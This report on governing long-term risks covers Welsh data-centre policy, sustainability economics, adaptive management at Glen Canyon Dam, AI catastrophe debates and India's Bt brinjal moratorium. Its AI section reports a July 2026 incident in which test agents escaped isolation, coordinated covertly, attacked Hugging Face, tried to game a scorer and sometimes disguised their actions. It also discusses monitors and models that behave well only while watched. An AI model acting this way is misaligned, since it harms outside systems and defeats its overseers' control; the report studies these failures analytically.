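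Wales got a new government in May 2026. The current commissioner, Walker (2026), welcomed its promises on food, energy and nature in *A Warning from the Future*, and some of those promises match his recommendations. The new government is now responsible for the review that the committee asked for.

### A request to pause data centres

In November 2026 Derek Walker asked the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had issued national guidance. Price's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* reports that he also asked ministers how they were applying the act to such decisions. A poll for his office found that 66 per cent of people in Wales were concerned about the centres' use of natural resources such as water and energy.

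Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026) explains why the question is urgent. Wales had 154 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2024, and five planned developments total about 1,450 megawatts. Welsh planning policy doesn't mention data centres. The UK government expects its growth zones for AI infrastructure to support at least 8,400 Welsh jobs, some of them temporary.

Ministers have so far used the act's language to reassure people. In January, the minister then responsible answered a question about water by saying that developments would continue to show how they contribute to "our wellbeing outcomes" (Senedd, *WQ98006*, 2026). The new government is still looking for investors. Shipton reports in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* that on 2 December the government revealed talks about a data centre on a former opencast coal mine, within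 days of a countryside charity backing Walker's call.

Walker's proposal concerns electricity, water and local consent. It would not limit what AI systems can do, and a developer could train the same model elsewhere. The act doesn't apply to private AI companies and can affect them only through public bodies, such as a council deciding on a planning application. Woodgate (2026) notes in the full briefing *Data centres in Wales* that Wales controls planning while the UK government controls energy and national security. When Cardiff Council approved a data centre in March 2026, its planning reports cited the UK government's classification of data centres as critical national infrastructure.

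### Solow, Hartwick and the capital test

The economist Robert Solow thought that the present owes future generations a general capacity to be as well off as their predecessors, rather than any particular forest or oilfield. In 1974 he showed that a society using up a finite resource could, under certain assumptions, keep consumption constant forever by building up enough machinery and other equipment to replace it.

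In 1977 John Hartwick worked out how much such a society must invest. The owner of an oilfield earns a rent, which is the price of the oil minus the cost of extracting it. Hartwick's rule requires society to invest all such rents in capital that people can reproduce, such as factories. If it spends part of the rents on consumption, the current generation uses up some of the wealth its descendants would have inherited.

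Later economists extended this to every kind of capital, including skills, knowledge and ecosystems. Let K<sub>i</sub> be the amount of one kind and ΔK<sub>i</sub> its change over a year. Its shadow price, p<sub>i</sub>, is what one more unit would add to well-being now and in the future, expressed in money. Society passes the test if

p<sub>1</sub>ΔK<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>ΔK<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>ΔK<sub>n</sub> ≥ 0

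Suppose a country pumps 10 million barrels of oil in a year, and each barrel is worth $40 in the ground. Its oil wealth falls by $400 million. If it adds $300 million worth of schools and ports, its wealth still falls by $100 million overall, and it fails the test even if national income rose that year.

The economist Kenneth Arrow and ten co-authors, some of them ecologists, applied the test to real countries in *Are We Consuming Too Much?* (2004). They estimated that between 1970 and 2001 the value of all capital in the Middle East and North Africa fell each year by an average of about 7 per cent of national income, mostly because the region sold oil and gas without investing enough of the proceeds. Income per person rose slightly over the same period, so income figures alone would not have shown the decline. The data left out many natural resources, including most fisheries, so some of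 the countries that passed the test may have failed with complete data.

### Weak and strong sustainability

The capital test is a form of weak sustainability, under which more of one kind of capital can make up for less of another. Supporters of strong sustainability deny that this always works. The economist Herman Daly argued that natural and manufactured capital are often complements, so more fishing boats are useless once the fish are gone. A strong rule requires society to maintain certain stocks separately, regardless of the total.

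The strong rule would forbid all mining if it applied to everything in nature, so its supporters usually limit it to "critical" natural capital that nothing else can replace. They then have to decide what is critical, and Ciriacy-Wantrup's safe minimum standard is one way to set the limit.

Defenders of weak sustainability can answer that a correct shadow price already accounts for this problem. As the fish approach collapse, each remaining fish becomes more valuable, until no number of boats can compensate for losing another. In theory, the two approaches then lead to similar policies, but nobody knows the shadow price of a stock that society has never lost, and ecosystems can collapse with little warning. Strong sustainability is therefore most useful under deep uncertainty, when a mistaken price could make permanent damage seem justified.

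Under weak sustainability, the Newport motorway would have been acceptable if drivers and businesses gained more than the lost wetland was worth. Strong sustainability would have ruled the road out if the wetland counted as critical. Drakeford took a position between the two, weighing the damage against the benefits but giving the permanent loss very significant weight. The act allows this because it has separate goals for the environment and the economy but does not forbid officials to trade one against the other.

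### Strong longtermism and astronomical waste

Both kinds of sustainability set a minimum for the future, while Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill want people to aim for the best outcome. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they argue that in today's most important decisions, the options with nearly the best effects overall also have nearly the best effects on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. These options also do much more good in the far future than in the near future. The argument depends on how many people may live later and on present actions having at least some predictable effect on them.

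Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" is an early example of this reasoning. He estimated how many people could live around the stars of the local supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Even if they all had ordinary human bodies, each second of delay in settling those stars would lose about a hundred trillion potential lives.

Bostrom nonetheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 per cent of a billion years is ten million, so his argument allows a delay of ten million years in exchange for a one-percentage-point cut in risk. Anyone who cares only about people already alive would accept only a much shorter delay, because those people would all die during one that long.

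In 2013 Bostrom applied this reasoning to sustainability. He compared humanity to a rocket in flight that is burning fuel at an unsustainable rate. It could use less fuel by hovering, but it would still run out and fall. It may do better to burn fuel faster for a while and reach orbit, where it needs hardly any. He therefore recommended aiming for a sustainable trajectory, a course of development with a high probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, rather than a state that people could maintain for a long time.

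A society that uses up a resource isn't necessarily acting recklessly, just as a rocket isn't wasting the fuel it burns to reach orbit. But nobody can calculate how much a civilization needs to use, as engineers can for a rocket, so almost anyone who wants to use up a resource or rush a technology can claim that the result will justify it.

### Three paths for capacity

Suppose a society inherits a productive capacity of 100 and can choose among three paths for the next three generations. A capacity of zero means humanity has died out.

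| Path | First generation | Second generation | Third generation | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Dip, then growth | 95 | 150 | 300 | 545 |
| Gamble, 90% chance | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,700 for the whole gamble |
| Gamble, 10% chance | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

A strict rule of non-declining capacity allows only the steady path. The dip breaks the rule because capacity falls from 100 to 95, even though the third generation ends up with three times as much as today's. If 95 were only what the first generation consumed, and it invested the other five, total capital would not have to fall and the path could be allowed. Even the steady path may fail a test of strong sustainability, because the total could stay at 100 while roads replace wetlands.

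Someone who maximizes the expected total over these three generations takes the gamble, and would prefer it to the dip at any chance of extinction below about 82 per cent, which few people would accept.

A longtermist would object that three generations are far too few. Suppose humanity can last for 1,000 generations, and the dip leads safely to a capacity of 1,000 from the fourth generation onward. The dip would then total 997,545. The gamble would have an expected total of 900,000, because the risk of extinction reduces its possible million by a tenth. Over this longer period, both the maximizer and someone who wants a sustainable trajectory would choose the dip.

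The longer period creates a different problem, because the maximizer would accept severe hardship in exchange for a very small reduction in risk. It would accept a safety measure that cut the first generation's capacity from 95 to 5 if the measure lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 11,000. The longer humanity might last, the smaller the reduction in risk that would justify the same hardship. Frank Ramsey met a milder form of this problem in 1928, when he calculated how much a nation should save if it counted future people equally with present people. In his example, the nation should save more than half of its income.

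Greaves and MacAskill's claim about what people ought to do covers only decisions in which the stakes are very high, the best option doesn't seriously violate anyone's rights, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. This limit would exclude a cut from 95 to 5, but it comes from ideas about rights and reasonable sacrifice that are not part of the maximization.

| Criterion | Path it picks | What it leaves out |
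|---|---|---|
| Non-declining capacity | Steady | The gains people forgo, and the chance that nobody will be alive to inherit |
| Highest expected total over three generations | Gamble | Everyone born later, and how gains and losses are shared |
| Highest expected total over 1,000 generations | Dip, then growth | Any limit on what the first generation must give up |
| Sustainable trajectory | Dip, then growth | How much hardship is fair to the first generation, and how to tell that the trajectory is safe |

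Non-decline barely accounts for extinction because it compares what successive generations have, which assumes that those generations will exist. Two countries with the same farms, schools and factories would score the same even if one kept nuclear missiles ready to launch within minutes. Measuring capital per person can make this worse. If a plague killed half the population and left the buildings standing, each survivor would have about twice as much physical capital. An economist could include the chance of extinction in the shadow prices, but those prices describe small changes and are a poor guide to the loss of everyone.

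### Non-declining capacity and AI policy

A duty of non-declining capacity would make governments track what AI erodes as well as what it adds. Human skill is the easiest example. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths in about 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so factors other than AI may explain part of the fall.

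Suppose a health service buys software to read scans. The software is worth £40 million, but the service's radiologists lose skill worth £25 million because they practise less. Total capital rises by £15 million, so the purchase passes the weak test. Suppose also that the software makes rare mistakes that only practised radiologists notice. If that doubles the value of their skill, the loss is £50 million and total capital falls by £10 million. The service may not discover the higher value until the radiologists have lost the skill, so it has a good reason to adopt a strong rule here and keep a minimum number of them in practice.

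Institutions are harder to value. If a few companies employed nearly everyone who understood frontier models, a country's total expertise could grow while its regulators and courts became less able to question those companies. The capital test would not detect this because it measures only how much capital exists, regardless of who controls it. A government that took the duty seriously would therefore set a separate minimum for public expertise, for example by employing enough specialists to test models without relying on the developer.

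The ability to reverse course would also count as capital. A tax office that moves its work to an AI system could keep its records in a form other software can read, sign contracts that let it change supplier, and hold a yearly drill in which staff work without the system. The time staff need to restore normal service would roughly measure the office's ability to go back. If that time grew from two days to two months, the office would know it was losing that ability, even as its daily work got faster.

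The duty would not require a government to develop better AI. A country that permanently banned new models and maintained everything else would meet the duty, even if the ban deprived it of the cures that Amodei expects, because the duty covers only losses of what people already have. The duty also would not stop a project with a small chance of killing everyone, unless the government added a separate limit on that risk.

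Wales's experience suggests that such a duty would also need agreed measures. The Welsh ministers publish national indicators of progress toward the seven goals, but the Auditor General told the Senedd committee that public bodies don't have to use them to monitor their own work. The commissioner complained that without a common framework nobody can assess progress toward the objectives those bodies set. If each hospital or ministry chose its own measure of human skill, a country could lose much of that skill before anyone noticed.

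## Glen Canyon Dam and whether AI governance can learn from failure

Measuring a loss helps only if officials then change what they are doing. Under adaptive management, officials run policy as a series of monitored trials and revise it as results come in. The ecologist C. S. Holling set out the method in a 1978 book, and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters helped develop it. They thought nobody could reliably predict how a forest or fishery would respond to a new policy, so managers would have to find out by trying policies in the field.

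Adaptive management has a passive and an active form. A passive manager chooses the best policy under whichever model best fits the data so far, and updates the model each year. An active manager keeps several rival models and chooses policies partly to find out which is right. Suppose a fishery yields 100 tonnes a year, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a larger stock of fish would yield 150. A passive manager who thinks the stock is already the best size keeps catching 100 tonnes and never finds out whether a larger stock would yield more. An active manager might cut the catch by 40 tonnes a year for three years to let the stock grow. The trial gives up 120 tonnes for an expected gain of 0.3 × 50, or 15 tonnes a year, which would make up for the lost catch in about eight years. Active adaptive management is therefore partly an expected-value calculation, but it only makes sense if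 the fishery will survive the trial.

### Thirty years of trials on the Colorado River

Glen Canyon Dam is on the Colorado River in Arizona, upstream of the Grand Canyon. Before the dam began holding back water in 1963, the river was muddy, warm in summer and prone to large yearly floods that rebuilt its sandbars. Since then the water below the dam has usually been cold and clear, and the sandbars have eroded. Rafters camp on the bars, and young fish, including the humpback chub, a threatened native species, shelter in the still water behind them.

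A 1995 environmental impact statement recommended smaller daily swings in the dam's releases and occasional artificial floods. The first flood came in 1996, and the government set up a formal adaptive management programme the next year. *Surprise and Opportunity for Learning in Grand Canyon* (Melis, Walters and Korman, 2015) lists nine floods by 2014. Another, in November 2016, released up to 36,000 cubic feet of water per second, two to six times the normal flow, according to KJZZ's *Experimental High Flows Begin At Glen Canyon Dam* (2016). Scientists photographed the sandbars, measured the sand in the water and counted the fish.

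| Trial | What managers hoped for | What monitoring found |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller daily swings in flow, from 1996 | Sand from tributaries would build up over several years | The river soon carried new sand away |
| Artificial floods, from 1996 | Larger sandbars | Larger sandbars if the flood came soon after new sand, but many more trout after spring floods |
| Steady flows in summer 2000 and the autumns of 2008 to 2012 | More young chub | No measurable benefit, and slower growth and lower survival in the autumn trials |
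| Cool water in 2024 and 2025 | No breeding by invasive bass | No young bass in either year |

The finding about sand did change policy, about ten years after it was published. By 2002 scientists had published evidence against the assumption that sand would build up between floods. In 2012, 16 years after the first flood, the government adopted a protocol for releasing floods soon after the Paria River, a tributary below the dam, brought in new sand. Melis and colleagues report that early results were good.

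They also report that only about half of the impact statement's predictions were correct. They consider the surprises more useful than the successes, because a correct prediction mostly confirms what managers already believed.

The results for the chub are harder to interpret. More young chub survived in the 2000s, after the reservoir fell and the water leaving the dam became warmer. Trout, which eat young chub, also became scarcer in those years. Either change might explain the chub's recovery. To separate the two effects, scientists would have to observe warm water with plenty of trout, and by 2015 they had not seen these conditions for long enough. A passive manager would wait for them. Melis and colleagues preferred an active test, in which managers would warm the river themselves if the costs and risks were acceptable.

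Critics complained that the programme had no measurable targets and rarely turned what it learned into lasting changes. Yet it did better than most attempts at adaptive management. In 2007 Walters looked back on more than 100 of them and judged most to be failures, because managers never ran the experiment. He blamed underfunded monitoring, officials who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead the work. A 2013 review by Martin Westgate and two colleagues found that only 13 of 54 projects claiming to practise adaptive management had published monitoring data to support the claim.

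Managers learned faster from the cool-water trial. Smallmouth bass, which prey on chub, began spawning below the dam in 2022. Two years later managers started releasing cold water from deep in the reservoir, which bypassed the turbines and so generated no electricity. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026), which runs the dam, puts the cost at $19 million in 2024 and $6.5 million in 2025, when managers cooled a shorter stretch of river for less time. The releases worked, but the Arizona Daily Star reports that the bureau gave them up in 2026 because the reservoir was at a record low.

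### Four conditions for learning from failure

The river's history suggests four conditions for adaptive management. The first is that people must be able to survive a failed trial and recover from it. A badly timed flood wastes sand and electricity, but managers can try again. But the Bureau of Reclamation warned that once bass were established, efforts to control them would be "difficult, expensive, and likely unsuccessful", so nobody proposed letting them establish as a test of their effect on the chub.

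Managers also have to see harm in time to act. They can photograph a sandbar the day after a flood, but chub are long-lived, so a bad year for young fish may not noticeably reduce the adult population until years later.

Trials must also be repeatable, because a single result may be due to luck. Melis and colleagues suggest waiting for two or three results from each policy and dropping it only if neither of the first two is positive. Repetition is more important because scientists have no comparable river to use as a control for the Colorado.

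Finally, the system must not change faster than people can learn about it. If a policy needs three trials, and each takes three years to assess, the river must stay similar enough for nine years that the first result still applies. Drought and invasive fish have already made this difficult on the Colorado.

AI changes much faster. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months. If three incidents were investigated one after another, at three months each, the work would take nine months, and a leading developer would probably have trained a more capable model by then.

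### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, argues that the first condition will not hold for the most dangerous systems. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he wrote that people must align AI correctly on the "first critical try". Aligning an AI means making it reliably pursue the goals people intend. He and Nate Soares develop the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has four steps:

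1. At some level of capability, an AI could overpower humanity.
2. If such an AI has goals that conflict with human survival, it will probably win, and nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
3. Developers must therefore do all their earlier testing on systems that could not win.
4. Those systems may behave well only because they could not win, or because they have never been in a position to consider it, so their good behaviour may not predict what a stronger system will do.

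Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but they can't bring the probe back if something fails in space.

The fourth step matters most for learning. For example, suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be trustworthy or opportunistic, meaning that it behaves well only while misbehaviour would fail. If an opportunistic model never slips by misbehaving in a test, both kinds pass every test, and after a thousand clean tests the developer should still put the chance of opportunism at 50 per cent. If it slips once in a thousand tests on average, a thousand clean tests reduce that chance to about 27 per cent, and 5,000 reduce it to under 1 per cent. Testing is therefore informative only if opportunistic models sometimes slip, and a more capable model may slip less often.

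Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that people must succeed on the first critical try, but disagrees that they can't learn much from experiments and failures before it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that Yudkowsky conflates these two claims. Christiano expects AI to improve gradually enough for researchers to study weaker versions of the same problems, and for earlier AI systems to help with the research. He also warns that developers can move on without solving these problems.

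Yudkowsky replies that capabilities may jump and break several safety assumptions at once. He also thinks some problems will appear only in systems that are already dangerous. Gradual progress would help with the first objection, but not much with the second, because capabilities would still eventually pass the point at which an AI could win.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that one decisive moment will come. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organizations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks, for example by improving cybersecurity. For adaptive management, slow adoption gives people more time to notice harm, and resilience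 makes more failures survivable.

A defender of the first-critical-try premise can answer that an opportunistic system would also do well on the minor tasks. And slow adoption limits only the power people choose to give an AI, so it offers less protection against a system that takes access for itself.

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he writes that he doesn't expect basic disagreements about AI to be settled until it is too late to change course, so he wants governments to act now and favours a pause. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, which he uses to express how many of those disagreements remain rather than as a precise estimate. In his view the second condition fails, because the decisive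 evidence would arrive together with the harm. However, researchers can also learn from evidence that isn't decisive. An incident can settle part of a disagreement, such as whether AI agents will attack outsiders without being told to.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran these tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone and offline. But agents exchanged messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among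 those 198.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the agents' records and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Most seemed to be looking for information about the automated scorer so they could make their cheating look legitimate. They had misunderstood how the scorer worked, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

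Other things failed besides the isolation. Agents had begun leaving one another messages during training in May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. Staff closed the gaps they knew about, rebuilt the shared service and resumed testing. By 8 July, agents had restored the message board and their internet access. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests.

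Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI then paused some training while it tightened the isolation of its test environments. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning when they use tools in this kind of training or in evaluations. The rule covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. When the monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is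 impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents.

Several of these facts support Christiano. Models that could not overpower humanity misbehaved openly, everyone survived, and OpenAI found plausible causes. Its review showed that attempts to probe off-limits systems increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training rewarded them. OpenAI announced its changes within six weeks of discovering the incident, whereas the managers at Glen Canyon took 16 years to revise their flood rule.

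Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the safeguards that OpenAI left off. In later tests, the software and instructions used for the public ChatGPT made the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both results suggest that ordinary precautions can greatly reduce the risk, though OpenAI did the testing itself and already knew what had gone wrong. Slow adoption gave no protection, because the attack came from inside the developer's own research systems and involved an unreleased model.

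The failed repair in early July supports Yudkowsky. OpenAI had a warning, fixed the flaws it had identified and saw the same behaviour return within days. In about 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined, agents had deliberately disguised some of their actions. These actions were small tests and easy to notice, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI learned from agents that mostly weren't hiding from its staff, and an agent that was hiding might have left much less evidence. But the incident doesn't show that any of these models wanted to overpower humanity.

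Outsiders could check only part of this account. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not assess the company's planned changes, so we can't learn from their findings whether those changes will work. On the Colorado, by contrast, scientists kept measuring the sandbars after managers changed the rule for floods.

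### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures can make matters worse by postponing failure. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she fell, so giving it to her would be wrong.

The same argument about AI has four premises: (1) a serious failure will certainly happen at some point; (2) the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be; (3) safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, when it first fails; and (4) people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people, so the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify.

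Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people without a safety measure. The measure would either prevent failure altogether or delay it until it would kill 10 million. Counting only the first failure, the measure reduces expected deaths only if it has more than a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing failure. An optimist who rejects the first premise must therefore believe that safety will become almost perfect. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and because each further step towards perfection is harder. They think a brief lapse could be disastrous even if AI helped to improve safety as fast as it became more dangerous.

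They also consider the reply that people learn from failures. They answer that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, and that fallible institutions may learn too slowly to keep up. But this answer weakens their own argument. If people learn nothing from an early accident and go on building more powerful AI, the later disaster may happen anyway, in which case leaving out the safety measure would add 10,000 deaths to the 10 million. Leaving it out helps only if the smaller accident leads people to stop or to improve their methods.

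Cappelen and colleagues partly recognize this problem. They describe a terrorist who will attack a village, a town and a city, and agree that it would be absurd to leave the village undefended to keep the first attack small. They reply that later AI disasters are not certain in the same way, and that an early accident might make them less likely. Their argument depends on how much an early accident would reduce that likelihood, and they give no evidence about this.

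Their argument also fits some safety measures better than others. They accept that handles fixed to the rock might be worth having, because the climber could grab one as she fell. Monitoring that catches an agent's first small violation is similar, since it gives people something to learn from while AI is still weak. Training a model until it passes a safety test may be more like chalk. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that when developers train against a detector of bad behaviour, they partly select for bad behaviour that the detector misses. Developers could reduce this danger by keeping some monitors out of training and using them only to check the result.

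## India's Bt brinjal moratorium: public deliberation and expert risk numbers

In early 2010 India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, had to decide whether farmers could grow a genetically modified aubergine. The decision depended partly on questions that trials could help answer, but it also raised the question of who should control the country's seeds, which no trial could settle.

Brinjal is the Indian name for aubergine. Its worst pest is the fruit and shoot borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel into the plant. The Indian seed company Mahyco developed Bt brinjal, which carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that protects the plant against the borer. The American company Monsanto owned 26 per cent of Mahyco. In October 2009 India's regulator, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, recommended releasing Bt brinjal to farmers but left the final decision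 to the government.

### Seven public meetings and a moratorium

Ramesh published the expert report behind the recommendation and held public meetings in seven cities. Almost 8,000 people attended. He explains his choice of cities in Outlook India's *Decision On Commercialisation Of Bt-Brinjal*. Two of them were in the states that grew half of India's brinjal, and two were in states where farmers had grown Bt cotton for six years. He also consulted state governments and scientists in India and abroad.

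On 9 February 2010 he imposed a moratorium, to last until independent studies established the crop's long-term safety "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals". The moratorium covered only this type of Bt brinjal, according to Lok Sabha's *Cultivation of Bt Brinjal* (2010), a government answer to the lower house of parliament.

Some of Ramesh's reasons for the moratorium concerned evidence. The developers had done the safety tests themselves, and scientists disagreed about whether the tests were good enough. Brinjal also cross-pollinates, so the new gene could spread to India's many local varieties. The national collection holds 3,951 samples of these varieties. Others were political reasons. All the states that wrote to him urged caution, public feeling was against the crop, and many people feared that Monsanto would control the food supply.

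Ramesh cited Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration but went further, requiring proof of safety before release, as the Wingspread statement would. He also required that the public be satisfied, a condition that is in neither text. A developer could pass every test and still fail this condition because people distrusted Monsanto. The moratorium had no end date, and the government had still not lifted it more than a decade later.

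### The trial in Bangladesh

Bangladesh approved four varieties of Bt brinjal in 2013. A public institute had developed them with support from Cornell University, so people there worried much less about a foreign company owning the seed.

*The Impacts of GM Foods* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2021) measured the effects in a randomized trial. An earlier version, *Economic and Health Impacts of Genetically Modified Eggplant* (2019), describes the design. A survey firm randomly assigned 100 villages to grow Bt brinjal and 100 to grow a conventional variety, with about six farmers in each village. Every farmer planted a plot of about 0.04 hectares for the winter season that began in November 2017. Both groups received the same fertilizer and similar training, including ways to control pests with less spraying.

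Bt brinjal raised yields by 3,564 kilograms per hectare, or 51 per cent, and cut pesticide costs by 37.5 per cent. Farmers' net revenue rose by 128 per cent. By the end of the season, borers had infested 1.8 per cent of the Bt plants and 33.9 per cent of the conventional ones. Among people who already had a chronic condition consistent with pesticide poisoning, those in the Bt group were 11.5 percentage points less likely to report a symptom of poisoning.

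These results are good evidence that the moratorium had a real drawback. Ramesh had pointed out that nearly 600,000 farmers in Andhra Pradesh were farming without chemical pesticides, so India had another way to reduce spraying. But in the Bangladeshi trial, training in pest control did little against the borer, which infested almost as many conventional plants after the training as in the season before.

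How much India lost through the moratorium is less certain. Shelton, Sarwer and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Bt Brinjal Cultivation in the Market Value Chain*, found a yield gain of only 19.6 per cent in a 2019 survey of Bangladeshi farmers, who were not randomly assigned to grow the crop. Indian farmers would also have bought Mahyco's hybrid seed every year, at a price that can't be estimated from the trial. Because the farmers in the trial knew which crop they were growing, their expectations may have influenced the symptoms they reported.

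### Questions the trial left open

The trial measured none of the ecological harms that worried Ramesh. It didn't test whether the gene spread to other varieties or wild relatives, and one season was too short to show whether farmers would abandon local varieties. It also didn't measure the health effects of eating Bt brinjal for years.

Pest resistance is another slow risk. If every plant in a district makes the Bt protein, the few borers that can survive it will produce most of the next generation. Farmers can delay this by planting a border of ordinary brinjal, where susceptible borers survive and breed with resistant ones. Trial staff checked that the borders existed, but outside the trial, only 52 per cent of the 101 growers interviewed for *Biosafety Measures, Socio-Economic Impacts and Challenges of Bt-brinjal Cultivation in Bangladesh* (Haque and Saha, 2020) kept them. However, *Impact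 of genetically modified Brinjal (Bt brinjal) on farmers’ income and production* cites research in several districts that found the borers still sensitive to the protein.

India could learn from Bangladesh's experience with Bt brinjal because most of the possible damage would have stayed local for years. A country that pauses AI development can similarly learn from other countries about AI's effects on jobs or its medical errors, but it can't safely wait for another country to find out whether a superintelligence stays under control.

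### Post-normal science

Ramesh's decision resembles the problems for which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed post-normal science. Their 1993 paper, *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, defines these as problems where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". The name refers to "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for routine puzzle-solving within an accepted theory.

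Funtowicz and Ravetz place problems on a diagram whose axes are uncertainty about the system and decision stakes, which include costs, benefits and conflicts of values. When both are low, applied science is enough, as when a laboratory uses standard methods to measure the pesticide on a brinjal. When either is moderate, people need the judgement of a professional such as a surgeon or an engineer, and may reasonably want a second opinion. When either is high, they call the problem post-normal.

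Releasing Bt brinjal met most of the criteria for a post-normal problem, but Ramesh saw no overriding urgency. Frontier AI fits the definition better, because developers may train the next model before anyone has settled the dispute about the last one.

For post-normal problems, Funtowicz and Ravetz want an "extended peer community" of specialists and everyone else with a stake in the issue to check the quality of the evidence. They argue that this is fairer and also improves the science, because people who live with a problem notice things that experts miss. Residents, for example, first spotted the pattern of symptoms that doctors later identified as Lyme disease. Farmers at the Indian meetings similarly had years of experience with Bt cotton, and many spoke strongly in favour of it.

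The Indian meetings were a poor way to check the evidence on toxicity. They averaged more than 1,100 people each, and a crowd that size can express support or opposition but can't review a safety file. A smaller group with time, access to the data and its own advisers would have come closer to what Funtowicz and Ravetz describe.

They also developed NUSAP, a way to record the quality of a number. It is named after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Funtowicz explains in a short guide that spread describes how inexact the number is, assessment is an overall judgement of it, and pedigree describes how people produced it. The table applies NUSAP to the Bangladeshi yield result and to a figure from a large survey of AI researchers, discussed below.

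| | Yield gain from Bt brinjal | Chance of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 3,564 | 5 |
| Unit | Kilograms per hectare in one season | Per cent chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment |
| Spread | Roughly 1,200 to 6,000, based on the standard error in the 2019 version | Many researchers gave 10 per cent or more |
| Assessment | Reliable for similar farms in similar seasons | Depends on the wording of the question |
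| Pedigree | Randomized trial with measured plots | Opinions about an event with no precedent |

David Wojick, who analyses policy arguments, suggested in a reply to Funtowicz that such ratings would only move the dispute to the quality of the evidence, which a policy's supporters will call good enough and its opponents will not. He is probably right, but a dispute about a particular rating is easier to examine than one about whether a crop is "safe".

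### Stirling's four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, distinguishes whether people can define the possible outcomes from whether they can say how likely those outcomes are. A single probability combines the two questions. His term "uncertainty" means what this report calls deep uncertainty.

| | Agreed outcomes | Disputed or unknown outcomes |
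|---|---|---|
| Reliable probabilities | **Risk:** how often spraying makes farmers ill | **Ambiguity:** whether company control of seed is a harm |
| No reliable probabilities | **Uncertainty:** when borers will become resistant | **Ignorance:** health effects that nobody has thought to test for |

More data can reduce uncertainty about borers but can't resolve an ambiguity. Two people might agree that Monsanto would probably dominate the market for brinjal seed and still disagree about whether that mattered. Stirling advises experts to give several answers, each conditional on stated assumptions, instead of one recommendation. For AI, an expert might tell ministers what to do if they regard permanent dependence on a benevolent AI as a catastrophe, and what to do if they don't.

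### The steps of participatory risk governance

Participatory risk governance brings affected people into the process before officials have made up their minds. In 2005 the International Risk Governance Council, a body based in Switzerland, published a widely used version with four steps:

1. Officials, experts and affected groups agree on what the problem is and which options to consider.
2. Scientists estimate the possible harm, while social scientists study people's concerns.
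3. Decision-makers judge whether the risk is acceptable, tolerable with controls, or intolerable.
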